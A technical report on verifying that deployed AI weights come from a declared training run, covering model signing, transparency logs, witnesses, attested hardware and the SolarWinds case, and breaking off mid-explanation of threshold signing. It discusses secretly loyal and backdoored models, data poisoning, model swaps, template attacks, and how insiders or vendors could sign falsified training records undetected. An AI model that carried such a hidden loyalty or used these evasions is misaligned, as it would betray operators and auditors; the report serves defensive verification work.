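# Binding Deployed Model Weights to Declared Training Runs: Signing, Attested Compute and Proof of Learning

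## What exactly would a government need to verify?

Binding a model's weights to a training run means producing evidence an outsider can check that the weights came from that run. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and the vendor stores them as files. During a training run, a program processes a large body of data and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model performs well. Anyone with a weights file can copy or edit it, and the numbers in it don't reliably show where they came from. A government that buys a model therefore has to check whether the file it received matches the vendor's account of how the model was made. Engineers have proposed digital signatures, processors that produce signed records of the software they run, partial recomputation of the run, and cryptographic proofs. These methods differ widely in cost, maturity and who could defeat them.

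Suppose an agency buys a language model with 70 billion parameters, or weights. The vendor shows agency staff a data manifest, which lists every dataset used to train the model, and a training log, which records the run's settings and how the model's error fell during training. The vendor then delivers 140 GB of weights. This is the expected size, since 70 billion parameters at two bytes each take up 140 GB (Harvard Edge, *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?*, 2026). But the size can't show that the weights came from the documented run, because any other 70-billion-parameter model in the same number format would also take up 140 GB, including one the vendor trained on different data.

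### Why the origin of the weights matters

The most serious worry about a weights file of uncertain origin is that the model has a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor without anyone disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. That actor, called the principal, might be a hostile state or an executive at the AI company. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the same work, includes in its definition that someone caused the loyalty on purpose. Some models would act on the loyalty only after a narrow trigger, such as a password, while others would look for chances to help the principal in every conversation.

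The experiments in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) suggest that questioning the finished model is a weak way to look for a secret loyalty. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the US think tank FAI, recounts a test in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. The auditors succeeded only when they had the weights and the training data. That result is the best argument for binding weights to a declared training run, because training data helps an auditor only if it is the data that produced the model.

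A model's origin also matters for more ordinary reasons. Townsend (2026), in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?*, reports research showing that a country-of-origin label can obscure which earlier models a product builds on. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one. When the customer was a US defence contractor, the code was 19% more likely to be hackable. Outputs alone don't establish whether anyone intended this, so an investigator would next want a trustworthy account of the training.

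### Four claims

The agency's question, "is this the model you showed us, and is it safe to use?", contains four separate claims:

1. The weights in use are the weights the vendor delivered.
2. The weights delivered are the output of a particular training run.
3. That run used the data, code and settings the vendor declared.
4. Nothing in the declared run implants a loyalty.

Claims 1 to 3 concern binding. If all three hold, the model answering the agency's queries came from the run the vendor described. Claim 4 concerns what such a run does to a model, which binding cannot establish. Even if the manifest is completely accurate, one of the files it lists could contain poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor (behaviour that a trigger switches on) in models of 600 million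 to 13 billion parameters.

Any one of these claims can fail while the others hold, sometimes without anyone cheating. Claim 1 fails if an intruder on the agency's servers replaces the real model with a separately trained, poisoned one, which Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap. (The same swap inside the vendor's network, before delivery, would break claim 2 instead.) The technical report *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an accidental failure in a Swiss academic project that publishes its data list, code and intermediate weights along with its models. When the team converted weights for evaluation, the conversion silently dropped a setting for how the model encodes the position of words, and the converted copies performed worse than the originals. An agency would therefore want its checks to cover the configuration files as well as the weights.

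Claim 2 is harder to verify than it looks because "the run" is usually a chain of runs. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the chain behind a 375-billion-parameter model. The team trained the model on 15.1 trillion tokens (word fragments), then on more carefully chosen text in four further stages. They then trained five copies with reinforcement learning, each in a different subject area, merged the five into one model, and trained that model on demonstrations. A vendor that documents the first stage in detail but skips the last has not accounted for the weights it ships. This omission would matter because Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet the later training data less strictly. The declaration should also identify any weights the training started from, as Apertus 1.5 started from those of Apertus 1.0.

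For claim 3, the agency needs to know which examples the run used and in what order, because even an honest list of datasets can differ from what the model trained on. The Apertus team had to discard its first run for the 8-billion-parameter model, partly because the run had left out the high-quality English web text, the mathematics and the code. The data was scattered across personal directories with no single manifest, and the launch scripts picked up only some of it. The 70-billion-parameter run stopped before it had used all of its planned image and audio data, because the project needed the machines for something else.

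### Weights, training steps and checkpoints

A toy model with one weight, $w$, can show what a training step does. The model predicts a number by multiplying its input by $w$. Say $w$ is 0.50, the input is 2 and the right answer is 1.4. The model outputs 1.0, which is 0.4 too low. The training program computes the slope of the squared error, $(2w - 1.4)^2$. At $w = 0.50$ the slope is −1.6, so raising $w$ reduces the error. With a step size of 0.05, the program adds 0.05 × 1.6 = 0.08, and $w$ becomes 0.58. The model now outputs 1.16.

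In a large model, one training step updates billions of weights using a batch of many examples. *The Life of a Token* (2026) puts the batch size for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at about 3.2 million tokens.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, usually with the optimizer's state (the running figures the training program uses to calculate the next weight update). For the toy model, a file containing 0.50 and a later file containing 0.58 would be two checkpoints. The K2-Horizon team published 68 checkpoints for its largest model, whose final weights alone take up 758 GB.

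Checkpoints matter because training is close to repeatable. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a snapshot of the weights as the "nearly-deterministic result" of the sequence of training data and the run's settings, including the random seed, a number the program uses to generate random choices such as how to shuffle the data. Anyone who has the checkpoint 0.50, the example and the step size can recompute 0.58, and will notice if the vendor recorded 0.61 instead. In practice, small hardware-level differences mean that two honest runs never end on exactly the same weights, so a verifier has to decide how much disagreement to tolerate.

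*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) formalizes claims 2 and 3. A vendor trains on data $D^*$ to obtain weights $W^*$, then gives a verifier a transcript containing the data $D$ it says it used, the settings and the checkpoints. A valid protocol accepts an honest transcript with probability at least $1 - \delta_1$. It rejects a transcript with $D \neq D^*$ with probability at least $1 - \delta_2$, whatever feasible computation the vendor used to forge it. Both $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ should be far below one half.

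Verification requires two properties, which Choi and colleagues call uniqueness and faithfulness. Uniqueness means that the vendor cannot find a second dataset that would produce the same $W^*$ through honest training. Faithfulness means that the verifier can detect made-up checkpoints. Without rules on how a run may begin, uniqueness fails because the vendor can declare that training started at $W^*$ and barely changed the weights.

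A government could verify a declared training run by repeating all of it, but Choi and colleagues reject this because doing it routinely would require spending as much on computing as all AI developers combined. They acknowledge that any cheaper check will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few data points. A difference of 250 documents in a corpus of trillions of tokens would be small enough to miss.

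### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common hash function SHA-256 gives the word "hello" a hash beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" one beginning 185f8db3. A 140 GB file gets a hash of the same length, 32 bytes, and changing any bit of the file changes the hash. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 so that finding two files with the same hash should take an impossible amount of computing.

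A hash identifies a file but does not establish the file's history. For example, *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of methods for reading risk from a model's internal activity, had hashes identifying exactly which compressed, 4-bit copy of a model it tested. The study could not verify that whoever made the copy had started from the same version of the original weights.

A commitment is a published value that fixes data its owner may reveal later but can no longer change. For example, a bidder in a sealed auction could publish the hash of "4,120,000" followed by a long random string. Rivals can't work out the bid, because the random string stops them from hashing likely bids until one matches. When the bidder later reveals both parts, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the bid hasn't changed. A vendor could do the same with its data order and random seed before training starts.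 This would fit the existing practice of the Apertus team, which froze its dataset list before each stage because the plan for drawing examples depended on the complete list.

For a manifest with many files, a Merkle tree lets the vendor prove that one file was on the list without opening the others. Suppose there are four files, A to D. The vendor hashes each one, hashes A's and B's hashes together, does the same for C and D, and finally hashes those two results into a single root, which it publishes. To prove later that C was on the list, the vendor shows C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The verifier recomputes the root from these and compares it with the published one. With about a million files, the proof needs only 20 hashes.

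A digital signature links a file to the holder of a key. The vendor keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key. It signs the 32-byte hash of the 140 GB delivery with the private key, and anyone can use the public key to check the signature against that hash. If someone alters even one weight on the way to the agency, the check fails.

### Hardware that vouches for software

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. According to ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), data sits encrypted in the machine's memory, the processor decrypts it only inside the TEE, and results are encrypted again before they leave. A hospital could use a TEE to analyse patient records on a rented server without showing them to the server's owner.

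Attestation lets a remote party learn what software a machine is running. The hardware produces a report containing a hash of the software and details of the processor, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines three roles: an attester supplies evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. In the running example, the vendor's training servers would be the attester, and the agency or its auditor would fill the other two roles. The report covers the software by default, but it ties the manifest to the delivered weights only if the training software also records hashes of what it read and wrote. The report is also only as trustworthy as the hardware, which ANSSI, the French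 cybersecurity agency, considers insufficient against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted attacks.

### Who might cheat

An outside intruder starts with no legitimate access. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, with the money and skill to break into a vendor's network and swap a file. An intruder may not need to break in, however. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) treats poisoned datasets and checkpoints as a supply-chain threat, since the victim picks them up and builds on them. A vendor deceived this way would declare its run truthfully, and claims 1 to 3 would hold, but claim 4 would fail.

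A single employee already has an account, and perhaps the right to edit training data or start a job. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, report researchers' calls for tighter limits on staff access after an alleged attempt to make secret recordings at OpenAI. That case concerns stolen secrets, but an employee with access to the training pipeline could also tamper with it. Controls that require a second person's approval are meant to counter this adversary.

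The vendor's leadership is a different problem because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, senior executives can often override security rules, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They may also decide who holds the signing key and what the training log contains, so nearly all the agency's evidence would come from the party under suspicion.

The buying government's own officials belong on the list too, although a procurement office may not think to include them. The bodies now placed to evaluate frontier models for the US government are all in the executive branch, which also awards the contracts, decides on export licences for chips and enforces antitrust law. FAI argues that an official who wanted a model loyal to himself would therefore have leverage over the vendor and no reason to report what the checks found. FAI wants Congress to set up an evaluator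 outside the executive branch. Evidence binding a model's weights to its declared training run can't protect against abuse by the agency if only the agency can inspect it.

Each method must be assessed against all four of these adversaries, and the results will differ. TEE makers, for example, explicitly exclude physical attacks and a compromised manufacturer from the threats they promise to resist. ANSSI classes anyone with great power to coerce suppliers as a manufacturer-level attacker. A vendor's leadership can physically access the machines if it owns the data centre, and a government may be able to pressure the chipmaker. An attestation that would stop a lone employee could therefore fail against either of them.

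## What does a signature on model weights prove?

A valid signature on a set of weights proves that someone with access to a particular private key signed exactly those files. For the agency with its 140 GB delivery, this is good evidence for claim 1, that the weights in use are the ones the vendor delivered. It is little evidence for claims 2 and 3, because a vendor can sign any file it likes, including weights from a run it never disclosed. Vendors can also sign a description of the training run, and several formats now exist for this. That signature shows that the vendor stands by the description, which may still be false.

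### How model signing works

A large model arrives as a folder. The weights usually fill many files, and beside them sit configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format for signing the whole folder at once. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released it in 2025, and Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe its parts. Signing and checking take five steps:

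1. The vendor's signing program computes a hash of every file in the folder, typically with SHA-256.
2. The program writes each file's path and hash into a list, called the manifest. (This is a list of delivered files, unlike the data manifest the vendor showed the agency.)
3. The program signs the manifest with the vendor's private key.
4. The vendor ships the signature and manifest together in a small separate file, which leaves the model's own files untouched.
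5. The agency checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files it received, and compares the results with the list.

If an intruder changes one number in one of the weights files, the signature on the manifest is still valid, but the file's new hash no longer matches its entry there. If the intruder also updates the entry to match, the signature is no longer valid.

The check protects only the files on the list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates, the files that wrap a user's text before it reaches the model. If the publisher has signed only the weights, an attacker can alter a template without invalidating the signature. Signing the full release and checking it when the model runs prevents the attack, but the paper reports that publishers on open model-sharing sites rarely do this. An agency should therefore specify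 in the contract which files the signature must cover.

The wrong model can also have a valid signature. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) points out that anything the vendor has ever signed will pass, so an attacker who controls the storage server can substitute an older version with a known flaw. The agency can prevent this by recording the hash of the manifest for the model it agreed to buy and accepting no other.

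### Whose key signed the weights?

OMS works with several kinds of key, the simplest being an ordinary key pair. The vendor has to guard the private key for as long as anyone relies on it, and the agency has to obtain the public key by a route that an attacker doesn't control. Otherwise an intruder who replaces the weights on a download site could also replace the public key posted beside them.

A certificate is a statement by a company that both sides trust, confirming that the public key belongs to the vendor. IBM uses certificates for recent versions of its Granite models. *Granite trust, safety and security* instructs customers to start from a root certificate issued by DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority, and to compare the fingerprints shown during the check with the ones IBM publishes.

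The third option is Sigstore, an open-source project that lets the vendor sign models without storing a long-lived key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the procedure. The training job, or the developer running it, first proves its identity through OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many "sign in with Google" buttons. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties a signing key to that identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The job signs the model and records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public list that helps the vendor notice signatures it never authorised. The agency can check the signature, certificate and log entry long after the certificate has expired.

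The identity may be a person's email address or an automated job. To check a signature, the agency has to state which identity it expects and which company vouched for it. For Granite 4.2 and earlier, for example, the expected identity is the IBM email address Granite.Preview@ibm.com. Ordinary Sigstore checks need access to public servers, so Kliukovkin's design uses keys or certificates for systems cut off from the internet. An agency with a classified network would probably do the same, or run a private copy of Sigstore.

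Checking who signed a model matters as much as checking that the signature is valid. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the OMS work, said in a 2026 OpenSSF podcast that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts "Llama" models from several uploaders, including Meta, which makes Llama, and security researchers who posted malicious versions to show that a familiar model name isn't enough. Any of those researchers could sign an altered copy, and the signature would be valid under the researcher's own name.

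Even a signature from the expected signer may come from a model's distributor rather than the developer that trained it. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* illustrates signing with a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 in NGC, NVIDIA's model catalogue, where customers check signatures against NVIDIA's certificate. The signature shows that NVIDIA published the copy, but a customer would need evidence from Meta to connect it to Meta's training.

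### How long the check takes

Almost all the computation is hashing, because the signature itself covers only a short list. An early Sigstore benchmark, run once on each machine, measured how long its tool took to verify a 14 GB model. Multiplying those times by ten gives a rough estimate for the agency's 140 GB. Kliukovkin measured 140 GB directly, using a file of random data.

| Set-up | Measured | Time for 140 GB |
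|---|---|---|
| Sigstore, 48 virtual processors, hashing in parallel | 14 GB in 1.8 s | about 18 s |
| Sigstore, 48 virtual processors, older method | 14 GB in 11.8 s | about 2 min |
| Sigstore, 2 virtual processors | 14 GB in 2 min 3 s | about 20 min |
| Kliukovkin, separate pass after download | 140 GB in 1,186 s | about 20 min |
| Kliukovkin, hashing during download | under 0.1% extra | about 2 s at most |

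The slow results come mostly from reading the disk. Kliukovkin's disk could deliver about 131 MB per second, so reading 140 GB takes nearly 18 minutes, not counting any delay from hashing. Hashing each piece as it arrives avoids the second read, so the check adds almost no time.

Checking a model once, on delivery, may not be enough. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) argues that models should be checked regularly because of the risk from insiders, ideally every time someone loads them. Its system hashes the weights on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model, and it ran up to 269 times faster than the paper's conventional baseline. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025), from Intel, takes a similar approach, partly to close the gap between checking a file and using it. With either method, hashing is fast enough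 that an agency has no good reason to skip it.

### Who signs models in 2026

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC since March 2025. IBM announced signatures for all its Granite 4.0 checkpoints on Hugging Face and still signs Granite models. In its instructions, however, IBM calls the feature "experimental" and warns of breaking changes. In *Securing AI supply chains* (2025), Cohere announced signatures for all the Command models it hosts on Hugging Face.

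Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, signs models when users upload them. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) described this as an experiment in which the site signs each model under the uploader's identity, with no extra work for the uploader. In the 2026 podcast, Maruseac described signing on upload and verification on Kaggle's servers as working features.

Fewer systems check signatures when a model is about to run. According to Maruseac, these checks still had to be added to PyTorch, a common software library for training and running models, and Ollama, a program that downloads models automatically. Red Hat's *Technology previews* describes a tool that blocks unverified models before a job starts, but the tool is still a preview. Kliukovkin found that checks during download were still manual and has proposed automatic ones for KServe, a widely used system for running models on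 servers. An agency buying in 2026 can ask for an OMS signature and expect a large vendor to provide one, but should plan to write the automatic check itself.

The specification is still changing. Version 1.0 of the signing tool came out in April 2025, and version 1.1 added support for hardware security keys that October. The documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) labels the software "Alpha". Version 1.2 was due soon when Maruseac spoke. Version 2 is supposed to hold many signed statements about a model in one file, including how it was trained or tested, whereas the current format holds only one.

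### Signed records of training

The same tools can sign a training record. An OMS signature contains a statement in in-toto, a general format for signed claims about software. Each statement has a subject, which lists files and their hashes, and a predicate, which contains the claim about them. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a note to the project's developers, ralphbean points out that a model signature, a provenance record and a bill of materials can all be in-toto statements with different predicates.

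A provenance record describes how a file was made. The usual format comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for judging how well software makers protect their build processes. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), an SLSA provenance statement identifies the builder (the system that produced the file) and lists its instructions and settings, along with the hashes of everything the build depended on. For the agency's model, the subject would be the hashes of the 140 GB of weights. The predicate would name the vendor's training cluster as the builder and list the learning rate, the random seed, and the hashes of the training code, starting weights and data manifest.

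An AI bill of materials is an inventory of the datasets, earlier models and software that went into a model. It is usually written in a standard format such as CycloneDX so that other programs can read it. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* reports that IBM published machine-readable information on the Granite 4.0 models and datasets as a first step toward a full bill of materials.

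*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a way for buyers to act on such records. Its list of training claims includes the versions and hashes of datasets, how the run sampled them, the code, the settings, the type of processor and the hash of the training log. Before a model enters a trusted system, a "promotion gate" checks the signatures, looks for unsafe file formats and scans for malicious code. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. In the paper's worked example, a team downloads a checkpoint that has no signing identity and is in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines it and records what is missing, so staff can ask for a signature or a safer file.

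*Attesting LLM Pipelines* is useful to an agency because it attaches a consequence to a missing record. Maruseac pointed out that in one proposed layout for OMS version 2, which puts each signed statement on its own line of a file, somebody could delete a line and the rest would still verify. A vendor could likewise leave out the record of its last stage of training, so the agency's gate needs its own list of the records a complete delivery must contain. However, the proposal comes from a four-page position paper, and its tests are still only planned. Tan and colleagues also accept that static checks can't fully detect subtle backdoors.

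*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) links the records into a chain. The vendor builds a Merkle tree from the hashes of all its training documents and signs the root as the first record. It then signs the weights together with a hash of that record. Later records cover any compressed copy of the weights, the deployed system and each answer, so a customer could in principle follow the hashes from an answer back to the training data.

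The document is an individual Internet-Draft that Sharif submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which has not adopted it as a standard. The first version, dated 31 March 2026, had an expiry date of 2 October and carried the standard notice that others should cite it only as "work in progress". A revision followed in August, and *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) still describes it as an individual draft. A government can borrow ideas from it but can't yet require compliance with it as an IETF standard.

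### Why a signed record can be false

The draft's example shows how much the customer must trust the signer. In its sample training record, the vendor states that all the data is licensed and that screening for poisoned documents flagged none. To check the full chain under the draft's procedure, the customer verifies every signature and confirms that each record contains the correct hash of the previous one, but no step tests whether training on the listed documents would produce the listed weights.

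The toy model from the previous section illustrates this gap. Its single weight started at 0.50, and one honest training step moved it to 0.58. Suppose a vendor secretly adds another example, gets 0.61, and signs a record that lists only the original example and gives 0.61 as the result. The agency finds that the signature is valid and that the hashes of the delivered file, which contains 0.61, and the listed example both match the record. It would discover the problem only by recomputing the step and getting 0.58.

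A real vendor could do this with a few hundred hidden documents, and the signatures would look no different. Liu and Tsai similarly point out that someone who makes a compressed copy of a model with a backdoor can sign it as validly as someone who makes an honest copy. A signature identifies who vouched for the file, but the agency still has to decide whether to believe them.

An honest vendor can also sign a bad model. NVIDIA signs just before publication, after training, optimisation and packaging, so anything that went wrong earlier is already in the files. Maruseac mentioned cases of interns sabotaging a colleague's training job by corrupting the checkpoint it restarted from. A vendor that signs only the final weights would then be signing the damaged model. Signing each checkpoint as the job saves it, and checking the signature before a restart, would catch this kind of tampering. It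 would not help against someone who corrupts the data before the checkpoint exists, or against executives who can order a false record.

A signed record is still better than an unsigned one because it fixes the vendor's account at a particular time, so the vendor can't quietly give a later auditor a different list of datasets. If an employee leaks the real data list, or an investigator obtains it, the signed hashes become evidence that the vendor made a false statement. That should deter some vendors, especially if the contract penalizes false statements. It probably won't deter a vendor that plants a secret loyalty, since such a vendor presumably expects never to be caught.

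### Letting someone else write the record

One way to avoid relying on the vendor's word is to have another party run the training and write the record. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a small version of this built at Ghent University. A developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings to the platform but can't log in to the machines or run code on them. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, a restricted software environment. It then hashes the inputs and outputs, writes an in-toto record and a CycloneDX bill of materials, and signs both with its own key. A customer can check any of the files against these two documents.

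The extra work took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds per job, whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231. But these were tiny jobs on a machine with a single consumer graphics card, and the longer ones only made more passes through the same data, so they had no extra files to hash. A frontier vendor would have far more to hash. K2-Horizon's 15.1 trillion tokens would fill about 60 TB at four bytes each, and one large machine would need a little over two hours to hash them at the fastest rate in Sigstore's benchmark. That is still trivial compared with training such a model, provided the storage can supply the data at that rate.

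The harder problem is that the platform accepts only pre-approved training programs, because a developer who could run arbitrary code might falsify the record. These programs are currently for simple classification and regression tasks in the TensorFlow library. Frontier companies write their own training code and change it often, so they would have to submit every change for approval. They would also have to hand their data and models to the platform's operator.

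Even then, poisoned data passes through if it is correctly formatted, as Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who broke out of the container could tamper with the training, and the operator, or anyone who stole the platform's single signing key, could forge records. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency might back such a platform, so that the vendor would no longer control the record. But if the buying government's officials are among the suspects, this would put the signing key within their reach. The team proposes next to run the training inside a TEE, so that a processor's signed report would support the operator's account.

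## What if the person who holds the signing key is the attacker?

An employee who can use the vendor's signing key could alter the 140 GB of weights, sign the altered files and deliver them. The agency would find a valid signature from the signer it expected, and every hash in the manifest would match. Transparency logs make a bad signature public so others can notice it. Threshold signing requires several people to cooperate to produce a signature. Both work well against one dishonest employee, but much less well against an executive who can give orders to everyone involved.

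### SolarWinds: malicious software with a valid signature

Many US agencies managed their networks with Orion, a program made by the Texas company SolarWinds. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by Congress's audit office, dates the break-in at SolarWinds to as early as January 2019. The federal government later identified the intruder as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

The intruders got a valid signature without having to steal the key. Krebs on Security (2021) reports that the security firm CrowdStrike traced the attack to a program called Sunspot. When developers opened certain Orion source files on SolarWinds' systems, Sunspot replaced them with altered versions before the build system compiled them. The intruders first tried this with test code, which went out to customers in an October 2019 update. By February 2020 they were inserting a real backdoor.

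SolarWinds then signed the result itself. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack* concludes that the malicious code was probably inserted before the final build steps, which include signing. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) dates the signature on the backdoored file to 24 March 2020 and reports that several infected updates carried signatures from March to May. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received one, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. The discovery began only in November 2020, when the security company FireEye detected an intruder in its own systems.

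Nothing in these accounts suggests that the people who held the key were dishonest, but customers were no better off than if they had been. Someone could attack a model in the same way, by replacing the final checkpoint shortly before the signing job runs. The agency therefore has to worry about both signatures the vendor never authorised and signatures the vendor made in good faith on the wrong file. A transparency log helps mainly with unauthorised signatures.

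### How a transparency log works

A transparency log is a public list that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones unnoticed. Sigstore's log is called Rekor. When a vendor signs a model through Sigstore, Rekor gains an entry that links the hash of the signed material to the signer's certificate.

The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, the structure that lets a vendor prove one file was on a manifest. Whenever the log grows, its operator computes a new root and signs it together with the number of entries to produce the tree head.

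An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree. It consists of the neighbouring hashes on the path from the entry to the root, as in the example with files A to D. The proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, for a log with about a million entries, and only 30 hashes for a billion. The vendor can send the proof with the signature, so the agency can check it without contacting the log.

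A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries to the log, without changing or removing earlier ones. Suppose the agency saved the root when the log held four entries, A to D. The operator then adds E and F, and the new root is the hash of the old root joined to the combined hash of E and F. To prove consistency, the operator sends the agency that combined hash. The agency joins it to the saved root, hashes the pair, and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had replaced B, the left half of the tree would have a different hash and the comparison would fail. For a million entries, a consistency proof takes at most 21 hashes.

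Sigstore is the only OMS signing mode that writes to a log. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that the signature file in that mode includes the log entry and its inclusion proof. With an ordinary key or a certificate, the file includes only the public key or the chain of certificates, so an insider who misuses the key leaves no public trace.

IBM's recent Granite models and NVIDIA's catalogue both rely on certificates, so their signatures would normally carry no proof of logging. In the OpenSSF podcast, Maruseac recommended Sigstore and described the traditional methods as a stopgap for organisations that haven't adopted it. An agency worried about insiders should ask for Sigstore mode and configure its own verification to reject anything else.

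### Someone has to watch the log

The log can't stop an insider who holds the signing key from releasing a model as if the company had signed it, because it accepts the insider's entry like any other. Sigstore therefore overstates the protection when it presents the log as a way to ensure that a "rogue insider" can't do this. Trail of Bits, a security firm that has been preparing Sigstore's monitoring program for production use, gives a more careful account in *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025). It explains that the log is useful because it lets people spot unexpected entries, and that it is much less useful if nobody looks.

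A monitor is a program that reads each new log entry and searches for a particular signer. If a dishonest employee signs altered weights, the vendor's monitor finds an entry under the company's release identity that matches no planned release, and alerts the security team. The alert may come too late if the agency has already installed the model. The agency could reduce this risk by waiting a few days before it uses a newly signed model, and by asking the vendor to confirm the release through staff who don't run the signing system. It should count the days from when it received the model, because Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledges that a log operator could more easily fake timestamps over short periods.

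Monitoring has also been harder in practice than in theory. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes an attempt to monitor the original Rekor log for misuse of the identity that signs one of the company's software tools. The identity had no email address or fixed public key to search for, so the monitor had to read every entry from every user. It read entries about 50 times slower than the log added them. The redesigned log, Rekor v2, lets a monitor read entries in bulk, which is roughly a hundred times faster, so a single process can keep up.

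Most users are still on the old log, v1. A Sigstore (2026) status report for the first quarter described a plan to make v2 the default within months, but Sigstore's *Rekor evolution* later announced that the public service would stay on v1 for the foreseeable future. Signers can opt into v2, but that alone doesn't protect a vendor, because an attacker who has taken over its identity could record the bad signature in v1, where the vendor may not be looking. The agency should therefore specify which log it accepts. The status report also mentions a website, then under construction, for monitoring Rekor. An earlier site, GopherWatch, already sends alerts about new versions of modules in the Go programming language.

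A vendor's own monitor is no use if the vendor's executives ordered the signature. Anyone can read the log, though, so the agency and its auditor should each run a monitor. They would see every set of weights logged under the vendor's identity, including a special version made for one customer. The entry contains only hashes, so it can't show how that version differs. If the agency is supposed to receive the same model as everyone else, it can compare its hash with other customers' hashes, but it can't do this for a model built specially for the government.

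A log probably wouldn't have exposed the SolarWinds attack either. The company meant to sign an Orion update in March 2020, so the entry would have looked routine. The log would have been most useful afterwards, when investigators needed a complete list of what the company had signed.

### A log that shows different people different histories

The log's operator could cheat by keeping two versions of the tree, which engineers call a split view. The operator would show the agency a version that includes the bad signature, with a valid inclusion proof, and show the vendor's monitor a version without it. Each version could be consistent over time.

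Independent witnesses make a split view difficult. A witness remembers the last tree head it signed for a log and cosigns a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one honest witness is enough to show that a log only grows, but ruling out split views takes a group. The agency's software rejects any tree head that lacks cosignatures from enough of the group. Witnesses don't examine the entries' contents, so they can't detect a bad model.

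Requiring more cosignatures makes it harder for the operator to show the agency and the vendor's monitor conflicting histories. Suppose both rely on the same 15 witnesses and require 8 cosignatures. Any two groups of 8 share at least 1 witness, and an honest witness won't cosign two conflicting histories. The operator could still succeed by corrupting that one shared witness. If both require 11 cosignatures, any two groups share at least 7 witnesses, and the operator would have to corrupt all of them.

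This reasoning fails if the two sides trust different witnesses. A contributor to the mailing list for Sigsum, another transparency log project, pointed out that the log could then show each set of witnesses a different tree without anyone noticing. An agency and whoever monitors the log should agree on a list of witnesses.

Witness networks are still small. The transparency.dev article describes 15 dedicated devices, called ArmoredWitnesses, held by custodians around the world. One team, TrustFabric, operates the network and is the only organisation staking its reputation on it, so the devices are less independent than 15 separately operated witnesses would be. Sigstore promised witnessing in *Rekor v2 GA* and enabled it a month later in version 2.0.1.

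On a classified network, the Sigstore signing tool can use a private log, but if the agency runs that log, its own officials could rewrite it. Outside witnesses would help, since they need only tree heads and consistency proofs, which are made of hashes and reveal nothing about the models.

### Splitting the power to sign

A log can expose a bad signature only after someone has made it. Threshold signing requires at least $t$ of $n$ people to work together to produce a signature.

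The mathematics goes back to a method for sharing secrets that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the private key is the number 7 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The person setting up the scheme picks a random curve whose value at zero is the key, such as

$$f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x^2$$

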